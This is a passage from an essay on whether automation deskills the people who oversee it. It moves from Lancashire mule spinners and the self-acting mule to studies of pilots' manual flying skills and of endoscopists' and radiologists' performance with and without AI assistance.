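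Some hand mules were still working at a profit when Chapman wrote in 1904, which he found astonishing. By then the reason was mainly economic. The yarn on these mules was so fine that the carriage had to move very slowly, and one spinner could easily do the winding for a pair. A pair of self-actors would still have needed someone in charge and could not have run much faster, so replacing the hand mules would have saved little. Self-actors on fine counts also still needed manual adjustment to wind the cone at the top of the cop, and in the twentieth century makers added two or even three driving speeds to make the movement gentler.

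The survival of the hand mule is good evidence that winding fine yarn took skill that the early self-actors could not replace. It is weaker evidence about the skill of minders on coarse yarn. Coarse yarn could usually withstand the mule's errors, so those minders could have done well without reaching a fine spinner's standard.

### How soon faults showed, and to whom

Most of the faults a minder could correct were soon visible. A piecer could see a broken end within seconds. Tight winding pushed the counter-faller down and, if it went on, broke threads. Slack winding let the yarn curl into snarls that anyone standing at the carriage could see. The minder usually had another chance to correct the speed on the next stroke, about fifteen seconds later.

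A mistake in spindle speed could still break many threads at once, because the same drive turned every spindle. If one over-tight stroke broke a tenth of the threads on a 1,200-spindle mule, two piecers would have 120 ends to mend. At three seconds an end, that would take them three minutes, plus the time spent walking and finding the ends. Meanwhile, more threads would be breaking at the usual rate. Someone without training could notice a failure on that scale, but working out which setting had caused it was harder.

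A cop wound too softly at the nose, by contrast, could look finished and leave the spinning room, and the tangles appeared only when someone drew the yarn off it. Metcalf and his partners recommended their 1871 invention because firmer noses, they said, would mean fewer breaks for the weaver and fewer leftover cop bottoms. The person who discovered the fault was therefore in another room or another firm, and by then the mule might have made many more cops with the same fault.

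That delay could also have given minders an incentive to wind a little too softly. This avoided the thread breaks that tight winding caused in front of the minder, which the minder's own piecers had to repair, but it left the weaver with the problem. Even a highly skilled minder could have chosen to do this, so a batch of soft cops is not in itself evidence of lost skill. The foreman was responsible for the quality of the yarn and so had a reason to check it, but the surest test of a cop was to unwind it, which used it up.

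The analogy with AI depends on whether minders missed faults because they lacked the hand spinner's skill. Nasmith, Chapman and the patentees record no such case. They blame bad cops on slipping weights, jammed clamps and the taper of the spindle. The lack of recorded cases is weak evidence that it never happened, because the patentees were selling mechanisms, Nasmith was explaining machinery, and Chapman was writing about the organisation of the industry. None of them had much reason to compare how well different minders spotted faults. Mill accounts, customers' complaints and union papers would be better places to look.

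For the mule, no documented evidence so far supports the fourth premise, that the overseer misses failures a skilled worker would have caught. The premise could be tested, because the use of hand mules and self-acting mules overlapped for a long time, and some minders had worked hand mules first while others never had. If any mill recorded spoiled cops or complaints for each minder, comparing the two groups on the same count of yarn would show whether skill on the hand mule made minders better at watching the self-acting one.

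## Whether the minder was deskilled

In 1835, while mills were still taking up the self-acting mule, Andrew Ure predicted in *The Philosophy of the Manufacturers* that the effect of installing it would be "to discharge the greater part of the men spinners" and to keep adolescents and children. His example was a factory owner near Stockport, who told a government commission that the change would save £50 a week by dispensing with nearly forty men at about 25 shillings each. Forty wages of 25 shillings come to £50, so the owner counted the men's entire pay as saved and allowed nothing for whoever would mind the new machines. His figure was also a forecast.

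*The Importance of Ideology* (Minoletti 2011) analyses returns that Lancashire cotton mills made to the government in 1833, when most mule spinners still worked hand mules. Mule spinners, nearly all of them men, averaged 25.66 shillings for a 69-hour week. Piecers, most of them children, averaged 5.39 shillings, and the women and girls who ran throstles, a simpler kind of spinning frame, averaged 7.75. Mills could choose whether to answer, so large firms are probably over-represented, but the wage gaps are wide enough to explain why owners were interested in the self-acting mule.

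Ure thought the owners wanted more than cheaper labour. He complained that the more skilful a workman was, the more "self-willed and intractable" he became. The manufacturer aimed to reduce the work to "vigilance and dexterity", which Ure believed the young could perfect quickly, until "mere overlookers of machines" had replaced skilled workers. Ure therefore assumed that watching a machine was easy. If he was right, the fourth premise of the argument from the mule to AI fails.

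Strikes gave the owners a more urgent motive. *Skilling and deskilling* (Brugger and Gehrke, 2018), a review of economists' views on machinery and skill, quotes Ure's account. According to Ure, during a strike in Hyde, Stalybridge and the neighbouring towns, several mill owners asked the Manchester machine makers Sharp and Co. to have Roberts, a partner in the firm, work on a self-acting mule. Ure expected the machine to rid mill owners of "restive spinners" and give them back control of their mills.

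Karl Marx gave much the same account as Ure, but condemned what Ure had celebrated. In passages that Brugger and Gehrke quote, Marx wrote in 1847 that English strikes regularly led to new machines, and that almost every invention since 1825 had come out of a conflict in which the employer wanted to devalue the workers' special ability. In *Capital*, twenty years later, he wrote that when a machine takes over a tool, "the skill of the workman in handling it passes over to the machine". Marx had read Ure, however, so their accounts aren't independent observations of the spinning room.

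Historians have since found good evidence for the motive. Brugger and Gehrke cite the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg, who pointed to inventors' testimony that a strike, or the threat of one, had prompted particular inventions. But an employer can buy a machine to weaken skilled workers and still need them. Marx's account of the factory also fits the mule imperfectly. He divided the workforce into machine operators, their mostly child assistants, and a small superior class of engineers and mechanics who maintained the machinery. The minder and his piecers resemble Marx's operator and assistants, except that minders also did part of the mechanic's job by tuning their own mules.

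### Who became minders

*When Piece Rates Work* (Huberman 1995) finds that mills employed more women and young people on the self-actor in its early years than they did later, but that the vast majority of minders were adult males. Huberman gives no yearly count of minders, so we cannot tell from the book how many hand spinners lost their places as mills changed over. The economic historian Robert Allen, whom Brugger and Gehrke quote, writes that Roberts set out to eliminate the jobs of high-wage spinners and "in that he succeeded". Roberts did eliminate the hand spinner's job, but Allen's claim is misleading about the men, because they went on to dominate the job that replaced it.

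Ure was closer to the truth about the first twenty years. Employers of coarse spinners could benefit from the self-actor without replacing their men, since the threat of doing so was often enough to make them work harder. The supply of women and young people who could do the job also made it hard for men in coarse spinning to build a strong union. By Huberman's figures, output per worker rose about 2 percent a year from 1830 to 1850, while earnings stagnated.

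Then the men's position improved. In 1872 a strike in Oldham, the centre of coarse spinning, involved about 200 mills and 20,000 workers. It ended with an agreed table of payments for spinning, called a wage list, which gave Oldham the highest rates for coarse yarn in Lancashire. By the 1890s the lists of Oldham and Bolton governed the pay of about three-quarters of the cotton spinners in Lancashire and Cheshire. The Brooklands Agreement of 1893 allowed only one general change of rates a year, of no more than 5 percent. Between 1870 and 1913 real earnings rose by about 1.5 percent a year, slightly faster than productivity.

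The minder's bargaining power grew during this period, even as machine makers kept improving the self-actor and its winding became more reliable. If that power had depended only on how hard the machine was to control, it should have weakened. Mules did become longer and faster, which made more work for the minder's team, but something besides the difficulty of winding must have been protecting the men.

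### Supervision, bargaining and skill

Lazonick answered in a 1979 article that men had authority over the piecers and a union that could defend their jobs. In Minoletti's summary, Lazonick argued that employers thought physical force was necessary to get the most work out of children and adolescents, and that men were better able to use it. Spinners recruited, supervised and paid their own piecers, so an employer who dismissed the spinners would have had to find other people to do this. Lazonick's *Production Relations, Labor Productivity, and Choice of Technique* (1981) refers to several unsuccessful attempts to undermine the system, some by employers and some by piecers.

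From 1810 McConnel and Kennedy, a large Manchester firm that spun fine yarn, hired women in place of men on some of its hand mules to save on wages. Minoletti, drawing on Huberman's research, reports that these women did not recruit, pay or supervise their piecers, so the firm had to employ more overlookers. It also wasted more cotton and spent more on finding workers. From 1820 it went back to men, who again took charge of the piecers. Another mill, Birley's, employed male spinners but did not let them supervise their assistants, and it too gave up its unusual arrangement in the early 1840s.

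Waste was expensive in fine spinning. Huberman (1991), in *Industrial Relations and the Industrial Revolution*, estimates from McConnel and Kennedy's accounts that cotton was 30 percent of all costs and that a fifth of this went on waste, so waste made up about 6 percent of the cost of the yarn. The firm's later records show that the men would not increase output unless they shared in the gains. The firm eventually accepted stable piece rates under the Manchester list of 1829.

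These experiments support Lazonick's view that supervision was valuable, but they do not clearly separate its value from that of skill at spinning. The women at McConnel and Kennedy may have wasted more cotton because nobody on the team controlled the piecers, or because they had less practice on those mules. They were also working hand mules, and the firm adopted the self-actor late. Its experience therefore shows how men came to control the work before the machine arrived, but is weaker evidence of what the self-actor required.

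Minoletti disputes Lazonick's point about strength. A fifteen-year-old Manchester piecer told the 1833 commission that he had worked for eight male spinners, who all regularly hit their assistants, and two women, who never did. The women asked the piecers to mind their work and gave them halfpennies, food, marbles and tops. This is only one boy's testimony, but a survey of nineteen Manchester spinning firms, published in 1842 and cited in Huberman's study of McConnel and Kennedy, also found that on average only 48 percent of spinners physically punished their piecers, so many evidently managed without force. Minoletti argues that employers believed in physical discipline and did not expect women to use it, so the belief could keep women out even if it was wrong.

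Freifeld gave more weight to the skill the machine still required, and her 1986 article puts "self-acting" in quotation marks in its title. In Huberman's summary, she argued that women did not take over the mule when the self-actor came because they had failed to pass their spinning skills on to the next generation of women. This explanation works only if minding a self-actor took skill that a newcomer had to learn from somebody. If any attentive adolescent could have done it, as Ure supposed, a break in teaching would not have mattered.

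The mechanical evidence supports Freifeld on this point, because minders still had to start the cops by hand, watch the winding and tune the mule. Huberman doubts that her argument applies to McConnel and Kennedy, where self-actors came late, but he found something similar there. As hand mules grew longer, spinners preferred boys as piecers because an assistant sometimes had to help push the heavy carriage. Males aged 13 to 20 rose from 14 percent of the firm's workforce in 1818 to 24.3 percent in 1838. Fewer girls could therefore learn spinning by working beside a spinner.

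An earlier case shows that women could lose the job while they still had the skill. Minoletti's sample from Samuel Oldknow's books for 1788 to 1792 includes women who spun yarn almost as fine as the men's, with an average count of 78.5 against 81.3, and earned 87 percent as much. By 1793 Oldknow employed no women spinners. His mules then had between 108 and 256 spindles, and Minoletti argues that even if the largest were too heavy for women, the smallest were not. A shortage of skilled women may have helped keep them off the self-actor in the 1830s, but it cannot explain why they disappeared from Oldknow's mules forty years earlier.

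The two explanations are compatible, since a minder may have needed both to manage piecers and to understand the winding. To test which mattered more, a mill would have had to put a good supervisor who knew nothing about spinning in charge of a pair of self-actors. Waste staying low would support Lazonick's explanation, while a rise would support Freifeld's. McConnel and Kennedy's experiment came closest to this test, but it changed both conditions at once and used the wrong machine.

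Mills in Fall River, Massachusetts, used the same kinds of mule as Lancashire and employed many spinners from there. Huberman considers the workers' skills equivalent. Yet permanent wage lists never took hold in Fall River, and employers went on cutting piece rates. Cohen, in *American Management and British Labor*, describes the contrast with Lancashire as craft control surviving in Britain and breaking up in the United States. According to Huberman, Cohen attributes the difference to Fall River employers' ability to defeat the union's demands.

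Huberman's own explanation is about trust, which he illustrates with a simple game between a spinner and an employer. The spinner first decides whether to work at full effort or hold back, and the employer then decides whether to cut the piece rate. The spinner's best result is full effort at a steady rate, and the worst is full effort followed by a cut. The employer would most like to cut the rate after getting full effort, but still prefers full effort at a steady rate to restricted output. If they play only once, the spinner expects a cut and holds back, which leaves both worse off than if they had trusted each other. If they expect to deal with each other for years, each can punish a broken promise in the next round, so the employer can do better by keeping the rate steady.

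In the settled towns of Lancashire, newspapers printed the names of firms that broke agreements, so firms had good reason to keep their promises. In New England, workers moved about more and firms changed their equipment faster, so firms gained less from a reputation for fairness. Whether Cohen or Huberman is right, similar workers on similar machines had very different amounts of control over their pay in the two regions, so the skill the mule required cannot fully explain the Lancashire minder's strong position.

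### What pay can measure

Wages alone cannot show whether minders were deskilled. Economists often use the extra pay of skilled workers to measure the demand for skill, but Brugger and Gehrke warn that in the nineteenth century this extra pay also depended heavily on whether a union could keep unskilled workers out of a trade. The mule spinners' union excluded women, so a high wage for minders could reflect either a shortage of people able to do the job or restrictions on who was allowed to do it.

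Wages inside the spinning room do not distinguish between these possibilities. Lazonick compares hourly earnings in Massachusetts and Oldham in 1891 and 1897, and his percentages imply that an Oldham minder earned about 2.1 times as much as a big piecer, the senior of the two assistants. Some of that difference may have rewarded skill. But the minder also had power over what the piecers received, and kept more when they received less. Bolton's list fixed the gross pay for the work and left the minder to bargain with the piecers over their share. Oldham's list set a share for piecers in principle, but an 1876 revision barred them from sharing in certain payments for extra work, even when they had done as much of it as the minder.

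Bolton's list also set lower rates than Oldham's for coarse yarn and higher rates for fine yarn. The economists Jewkes and Gray, who studied the lists in the 1930s, wrote that such differences had "no real relation to technical conditions". In the mid-1890s a mill in Darwen, a coarse-spinning town, began to spin fine yarn and paid for it at the lower Oldham rates. Its workers demanded the Bolton rates. Most of the other employers in the region supported the workers, to protect the lists, and the mill went back to coarse yarn. The dispute was about which town's custom applied, and the minders' skill was the same under either list.

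A strong union did not always mean higher pay, either. By Lazonick's figures, a Massachusetts mule spinner earned 32 percent more than an Oldham minder in 1891 and 44 percent more in 1897, although Massachusetts employers had more power over their spinners. Huberman attributes this to the better alternatives a strong, hard-working man had in America, which meant mills had to offer more to keep him. His wage therefore reflected the other jobs he could have taken as well as the one he had.

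Rising pay is equally hard to interpret. Adjusted for shorter hours, Oldham minders' earnings rose by 32 percent between 1870 and 1900. Huberman attributes 5 percentage points of this to higher rates on the list, about 15 to the minders' share of the gains from better machinery, and the remaining 12 to greater effort. But he found that last figure by subtraction, so it would also include any improvement in the minders' skill. Some employers also bought inferior cotton, which broke more often and gave the whole team more mending to do. A minder could work harder and earn more without learning anything new about winding.

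Hand spinners also had unions, so the 25 shillings in Ure's example did not reflect their skill alone. Bargaining affected wages both before and after the self-actor, by different amounts. Comparing those wages could not show that the job had kept its skill, and a fall in wages would not have shown that the skill had gone.

Recruitment is slightly better evidence. In 1853 and 1854 the spinners of Preston struck because employers would not reverse an earlier wage cut, and they lost. For the rest of the decade, firms that had tried to force wages down had trouble finding high-quality workers. In 1859 Preston's employers agreed to a wage list that raised minders' pay to the level of other districts. Firms should not have had trouble hiring if anyone who could watch a machine could have done the job. But "high-quality" may have meant reliable or hard-working rather than skilled, and employers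 had reasons to value those qualities in someone who ran a team.

### Mental strain and the wider economy

Sixty years after Ure, the German economist Schulze-Gaevernitz came to nearly the opposite conclusion about the same job. In *The Cotton Trade in England and on the Continent* (1895), he wrote that the perfect machine "simply requires watching", but that watching demanded more attention as machines became larger, faster and more complicated. He argued that mental strain had replaced muscular effort, and that an Oldham minder with 2,500 spindles had far more responsibility than a hand spinner with a few hundred. He added that complicated machines needed "a certain humouring" from someone who understood the technical ideas built into them.

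The contrast in spindles is exaggerated. It holds for the early hand mules, but according to Huberman the average mule in fine spinning grew from about 144 spindles in 1790 to 600 in the 1820s and 1,200 by the late 1830s. Many of the last hand spinners therefore worked large machines too. Schulze-Gaevernitz was also arguing that modern industry needed well-fed workers with shorter hours, which gave him a reason to emphasise how demanding their work was.

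More importantly, strain and responsibility are different from skill. A night watchman may guard a valuable warehouse and find staying alert exhausting, but his job can be learned in a day. Similarly, a minder with more spindles could spoil more yarn through carelessness, but did not necessarily need longer training. The remark about humouring the machine is better evidence of skill, because it fits the tuning that minders did. Schulze-Gaevernitz therefore makes a good case that Ure underestimated the job, but does not show that minding took as much skill as hand spinning.

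Brugger and Gehrke find no clear evidence that technical change in eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Britain as a whole was mainly deskilling or mainly the reverse. The answer depends on how skill is measured. Literacy rose over the long run, but for reasons that often had little to do with machinery. Jeffrey Williamson found that the extra pay of skilled workers in England rose sharply in the first half of the nineteenth century, whereas Gregory Clark found that it fell sharply. By one contemporary estimate, more than 60 percent of workers in England and Wales in 1867 still had some skill.

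Brugger and Gehrke conclude that skills changed and became more unevenly distributed. Employers wanted more highly skilled engineers and mechanics, and also many more workers for simple tasks. Charles Babbage, the mathematician who designed early calculating machines, had argued in 1835 that people who looked only at the worker running a machine forgot the skill that went into building it.

Totals for the whole economy are a fair reply to the claim that machinery made Britain less skilled, but they are less reassuring about oversight because they can't show whether the minder was deskilled. A fitter at Platt Brothers might understand a quadrant better than any hand spinner had understood winding, yet he was not standing beside the mule when the threads began to tighten. If skill moved from the spinning room to the machine shop, the country could have had as much as before while the person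 watching the machine had less.

Citing Lazonick, Brugger and Gehrke write that the self-actor increased the employment of children and unskilled women but also raised the demand for skilled spinners. The first claim may be true of the piecers or of the machine's early years, but it would poorly describe the minders Huberman found. The second is about how many skilled workers the industry wanted, and that number can rise even while each of their jobs takes less skill.

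All of this evidence concerns job deskilling, not skill decay. The self-actor reduced the skill and strength needed for winding but left the minder with other skilled work. On coarse yarn, the minder's job probably took less spinning skill than the hand spinner's, though clearly more than Ure expected, and wages cannot make this comparison more precise. These historians did not test whether hand spinners who moved to the self-actor could still wind by hand years later. Freifeld's argument involves a loss of training among the women who were kept off the mule, not among the men who minded it.

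## Loss of practice: what happens to a skill that automation leaves unused

A spinner who moved from a hand mule to a self-acting one no longer had to turn the fly-wheel that wound the yarn, though he may still have known how. Researchers have since tested pilots and doctors whose work has been partly automated, and the results give some idea of which skills fade and how quickly.

### What fades first

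*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about industrial plants where "machine-minding" operators watched automatic controls and took over when something went wrong. One of their skills was moving a process to a new level, such as a higher temperature. An experienced operator does this smoothly with very few actions, while a beginner overshoots, corrects too far and overshoots the other way. Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator who has spent a long time only watching may perform like a beginner, because physical skills deteriorate without use, "particularly the refinements of gain and timing" (gain is how far to move a control for a given error).

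In an emergency, a rusty operator can't predict what an action will do, and so has to wait for the result before planning the next one. If the process then behaves oddly, the operator can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the last action was misjudged. Each misjudgement also needs another correction, which adds to the operator's work. Since something has usually gone wrong by the time a person takes over, Bainbridge thought the operator needed more skill then than at other times.

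Hand winding on the mule also depended on gain and timing. If Bainbridge was right, a minder who went back to a hand mule after some years on a self-acting one would still have known what to do but would have wound the yarn roughly.

Knowledge becomes harder to retrieve when people rarely use it. Bainbridge's example is a school subject that someone passed an exam in and hasn't thought about since. An operator needs this kind of knowledge to work out how to respond to an unfamiliar fault, which no written procedure covers.

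Someone can also take over badly without having lost any skill. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants would come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing. A person who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system hasn't had that time. A fair test of skill decay therefore has to let people catch up with the situation first.

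The standard reference on how these losses compare is a 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues, which pooled the results of earlier studies. According to Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, it found that skills decay with disuse, and that they decay faster in tasks that depend on thinking or accuracy than in physical ones. Gan and Gan also cite work by Vlasblom and colleagues on safety-critical professions, where retention depended on how good the initial training was, how much practice or refresher training people got, and how complex the task was. Unused skills therefore decay at different rates, and a mule spinner with twenty years' practice should have kept more than a piecer who had just learned to wind.

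### Pilots who fly by hand less often

Airline pilots are good subjects for this question because autopilots do most of their flying, and researchers can safely switch the automation off in a simulator. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator under three conditions: with the automation on, by hand, and by hand with only basic instrument readings. The researchers counted how often a pilot strayed significantly from the correct speed, altitude or course.

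The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft well, even those who said they rarely practised. They did worse at the thinking that manual flight requires. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) gives the example of keeping track of the plane's position without a map display. Arthur and colleagues would predict this pattern, in which the physical skill holds up better than the mental one.

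The study is weaker evidence of decay than of a difference between the two kinds of skill. It tested only sixteen pilots, and a single set of simulator flights can't show what they could do ten years earlier. Finding your position without a map is also harder than reading it off a screen, so even pilots who practised every week might have made some of the errors.

Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion about basic flying. Thirty airline pilots flew five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation, and their performance was below the standard for an airline transport pilot certificate. Pilots who held that certificate must once have met the standard, which provides at least an implied earlier measurement for them. But people prepare for a licensing test, and a pilot who falls short years later without preparation might meet the standard again after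 an hour's practice.

Other researchers have asked whether pilots who fly by hand more often do it better. Gan and Gan cite simulator tests by Ebbatson and colleagues, published in 2010, in which manual handling was related to recent flying experience. In a larger study, *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hörmann (2016) randomly selected 126 airline pilots and had each fly a runway approach by hand, using the instrument needles that show how far the plane is from the correct path. Recent flight practice was a significantly better predictor of their performance than time since flight school, total flying experience, or experience on that type of aircraft.

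This result matters for the third premise of the argument from the mule, that skill declines without practice, because it suggests that long experience does not protect the finer parts of a physical skill forever. Casner and colleagues counted errors large enough to matter in operation, while Haslbeck and Hörmann measured fine-motor control, which may explain why their findings seem to conflict. A pilot can follow the needles less smoothly than before and still land safely.

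Haslbeck and Hörmann's subtitle says that automation "erodes" these skills, which is a little stronger than their study design supports. They were most concerned about long-haul crews, who use automation intensively but also make only a few flights a month. A long-haul pilot would get few landings even in a plane with no autopilot. The study shows that recent practice and skill are correlated, and it is reasonable to think that practice produces the skill, but the study can't separate the effect of automation from the effect of long flights.

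### What slows the loss

Casner's team recommended more practice for pilots, on real flights or in simulators. Inside Science reported that some airlines were encouraging pilots to turn the autopilot off occasionally. Some regulators require a minimum amount of practice.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or having them practise on simulators if managers dismissed that idea. A very primitive simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but learning fast, accurate reactions requires one that closely imitates the real thing. No simulator can reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommended preparing operators for these by teaching general problem-solving strategies.

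Some operators practise without being told to. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. She presented this as a sign of how much their skill meant to them. It is also a reason to check the second premise of the argument, that an overseer stops practising the old work. An employer's description of the job may not show whether people have stopped.

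### The colonoscopy study

The closest thing to a direct measurement of how using AI affects an expert's unaided performance comes from colonoscopy. The doctor, an endoscopist, passes a camera through the patient's colon to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the percentage of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. An AI tool can analyse the video and mark suspected growths on the screen.

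Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that were taking part in a trial of an AI tool for colonoscopy. The centres introduced the tool between 25 November and 14 December 2021. From then on, the date of each examination determined whether the doctor used AI. The researchers left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the tool arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it. They then compared colonoscopies done without AI in about the three months before the tool arrived with those done without AI in about the three months after.

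Nineteen endoscopists did all the examinations. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience. Before they began using the AI, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 percent. After they began using it, they found one in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without it, or 22.4 percent. The fall was 6 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval (roughly the range of values that fit the data) of 1.6 to 10.5 points. The rate fell at all four centres, and only four of the endoscopists improved.

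The growths the doctors missed were probably the less dangerous ones. The number of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, hardly changed per examination, and the doctors found six cancers before and eight after. These numbers are too small to rule out a difference.

### Did the doctors lose skill?

A lower detection rate can mean that doctors missed more adenomas or that their patients had fewer. The later patients were slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62. The endoscopists found adenomas in 35.6 percent of patients aged 60 or over but only 14.8 percent of younger ones. Still, age alone would have lowered the overall rate by six points only if the share of older patients had fallen by about 29 percentage points, and a three-year change in the median suggests a much smaller shift. The later group also included more men, who have more adenomas, which should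 have raised the rate. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age group and sex, and the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 percent lower after AI was introduced.

The reason for the examination is a more serious problem. It was unknown for more than a third of the patients, and the analysis divided patients only crudely, into those with alarm symptoms, such as bleeding or weight loss, and everyone else. In a Norwegian trial of a similar tool, endoscopists found polyps (growths of any kind) of at least five millimetres in 56 percent of patients under surveillance because of earlier polyps or cancer, but in only 30 percent of those who came because of symptoms. A modest change in who was referred to the Polish centres could therefore have moved the rate by several points, and the missing data could have hidden that change.

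One reason to suspect such a change is that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, even though the second figure excludes the first 100 at each centre. The new patients may have been less likely to have adenomas, or the doctors may have been more hurried. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a gastroenterologist's commentary on the study, points out that it did not report withdrawal time, which is how long the doctor spends inspecting the colon while pulling the camera out. Without this, nobody can tell whether the examinations had become more hurried.

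The results with AI make a change in patients or workload look more likely. In the second period, the same doctors using AI found adenomas in 186 of 734 patients, or 25.3 percent. That was also lower than their 28.4 percent without AI in the first period, although the difference was not statistically significant. In 20 earlier randomised trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite, AI had raised detection by about eight percentage points. If the patients and working conditions had stayed the same, one would expect detection with AI to be well above 28 percent. Something seems to have lowered detection both with and without AI. It could have been reduced skill, busier clinics or healthier patients.

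Even if the AI was responsible, lack of practice is an odd explanation, because the doctors had hardly stopped practising. They still did 648 colonoscopies without AI in the second period, only about a fifth fewer than in the first. Budzyń and colleagues argue that doctors with this much experience were unlikely to change much in skill over such a short time. They use this to dismiss the possibility that the doctors had got worse for unrelated reasons, but it counts equally against the idea that the AI had reduced their skill in three months.

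The researchers' preferred explanation is reduced effort. They suggest that people who get used to relying on AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they have to work without it. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less over the image when AI was helping. If a doctor keeps looking less carefully after the AI is turned off, that is a bad habit rather than skill decay. It matters just as much to the patient, but a reminder to search the whole screen might fix it without months of retraining.

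Doctors and researchers raised other objections when the study appeared. Zhou found it unclear whether all the later patients examined without AI had been randomly assigned to that group. She also noted that the overall detection rate of 25.7 percent was below the American target of 35 percent, so the result might not apply to better-performing clinics. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the fall.

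In a letter to the journal, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accepted the result but interpreted it as "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise less of what a tool reliably does for them and turn their attention to other parts of the task, such as making sure they have seen every fold of the colon. They considered this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills needed when the AI is absent or wrong. This is plausible, but the study did not measure whether the doctors had improved at anything else, and they had got worse on the measure it did use. In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors described their work as "hypothesis-generating" and called for better trials to test whether the effect was real.

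### Two contrary results

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, had already followed one Japanese centre from 2021 to 2023. The centre put AI in half of its endoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between the rooms. The researchers compared 2,356 patients from each kind of room, matched on their characteristics, and found that detection without AI did not decline over the three years. The arrangement resembled the Polish one in that AI was in regular use at the centre throughout.

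The Norwegian trial, which appeared in June 2026, was designed to look for both learning and deskilling. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Six were experienced, with more than 1,000 colonoscopies each, and seven were not. Together they did 5,013 examinations. Yuichi Mori worked on both this trial and the Polish study, so their disagreement is not between rival research groups.

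The Norwegian researchers counted examinations that found a polyp of at least five millimetres, whereas the Polish rate included adenomas of any size. So the percentages below can be compared within each row but not between countries.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | Using AI | Without AI, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
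| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced Norwegian endoscopists while they had it. After it was removed, neither the inexperienced nor the experienced group differed significantly from its starting performance. Three of the six experienced endoscopists had improved and three had got worse.

Pedersen and colleagues think the timing of the tests may explain why their result differs from the Polish one. The Polish doctors were tested during the same months in which they were using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors were tested only after AI was no longer available. If exposure to AI lowers performance temporarily, the effect would appear in the Polish results but might not appear in the Norwegian ones. The Japanese result is harder to explain this way.

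Skill decay would produce nearly the opposite pattern. The Norwegians used AI throughout the middle phase, so they missed more unaided practice than the Poles, who kept alternating between working with and without it. If missed practice were the problem, the Norwegians should have declined more. They didn't, which suggests that the Polish fall, if AI caused it at all, had more to do with how carefully the doctors looked while they were used to having help.

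The Norwegian trial also has weaknesses. Everyone went through the phases in the same order and there was no comparison group, so ordinary learning over time could have concealed a loss of skill. This is most likely among the inexperienced doctors, and three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The results after the AI was removed were averaged over several months of renewed practice, which could have hidden an early drop. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3 percent to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the Polish one. The trial is good evidence against a large, lasting loss of skill, but it can't rule out a smaller or shorter one.

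### Better with AI, worse without it

None of this means that AI makes screening worse. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of AI in breast screening, which randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to one of two procedures. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, an AI system's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and the system marked suspicious areas for them.

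Screening detected 80.5 percent of cancers with AI and 73.8 percent without it. In both groups, 98.5 percent of women without cancer were correctly given the all-clear. Interval cancers, those diagnosed between screening rounds, were slightly rarer with AI, at 1.55 per thousand women instead of 1.76, although this difference could be chance. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, AI also reduced radiologists' reading work by 44 percent.

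Large benefits have appeared in colonoscopy too. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in American veterans' hospitals, in which AI raised adenoma detection among endoscopists of every skill level.

The Swedish trial measured how well radiologists and AI did together. The Polish study asked how well doctors did alone after getting used to AI. A hospital could see improvement on the first measure and decline on the second. Suppose, purely for illustration, that Swedish radiologists lost as much unaided ability as the Polish endoscopists appeared to, so that without AI they would now detect 67.8 percent of cancers instead of 73.8. If the AI is unavailable for a fraction f of examinations, the overall detection rate is

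(1 − f) × 80.5 + f × 67.8.

This stays above the old 73.8 percent until f reaches about 0.53. Screening would become worse overall than it was before only if the AI were unavailable for more than half of all examinations.

That might reasonably reassure a hospital administrator, but it is less reassuring for a woman whose mammogram is read while the system is down, because any cancer she has is now more likely to be missed than if the hospital had never bought the system. The calculation also assumes that everyone knows when the AI has stopped working. If it keeps running but begins to miss a certain kind of tumour, the radiologist has to notice, and the tendency to trust a system's output makes that harder.

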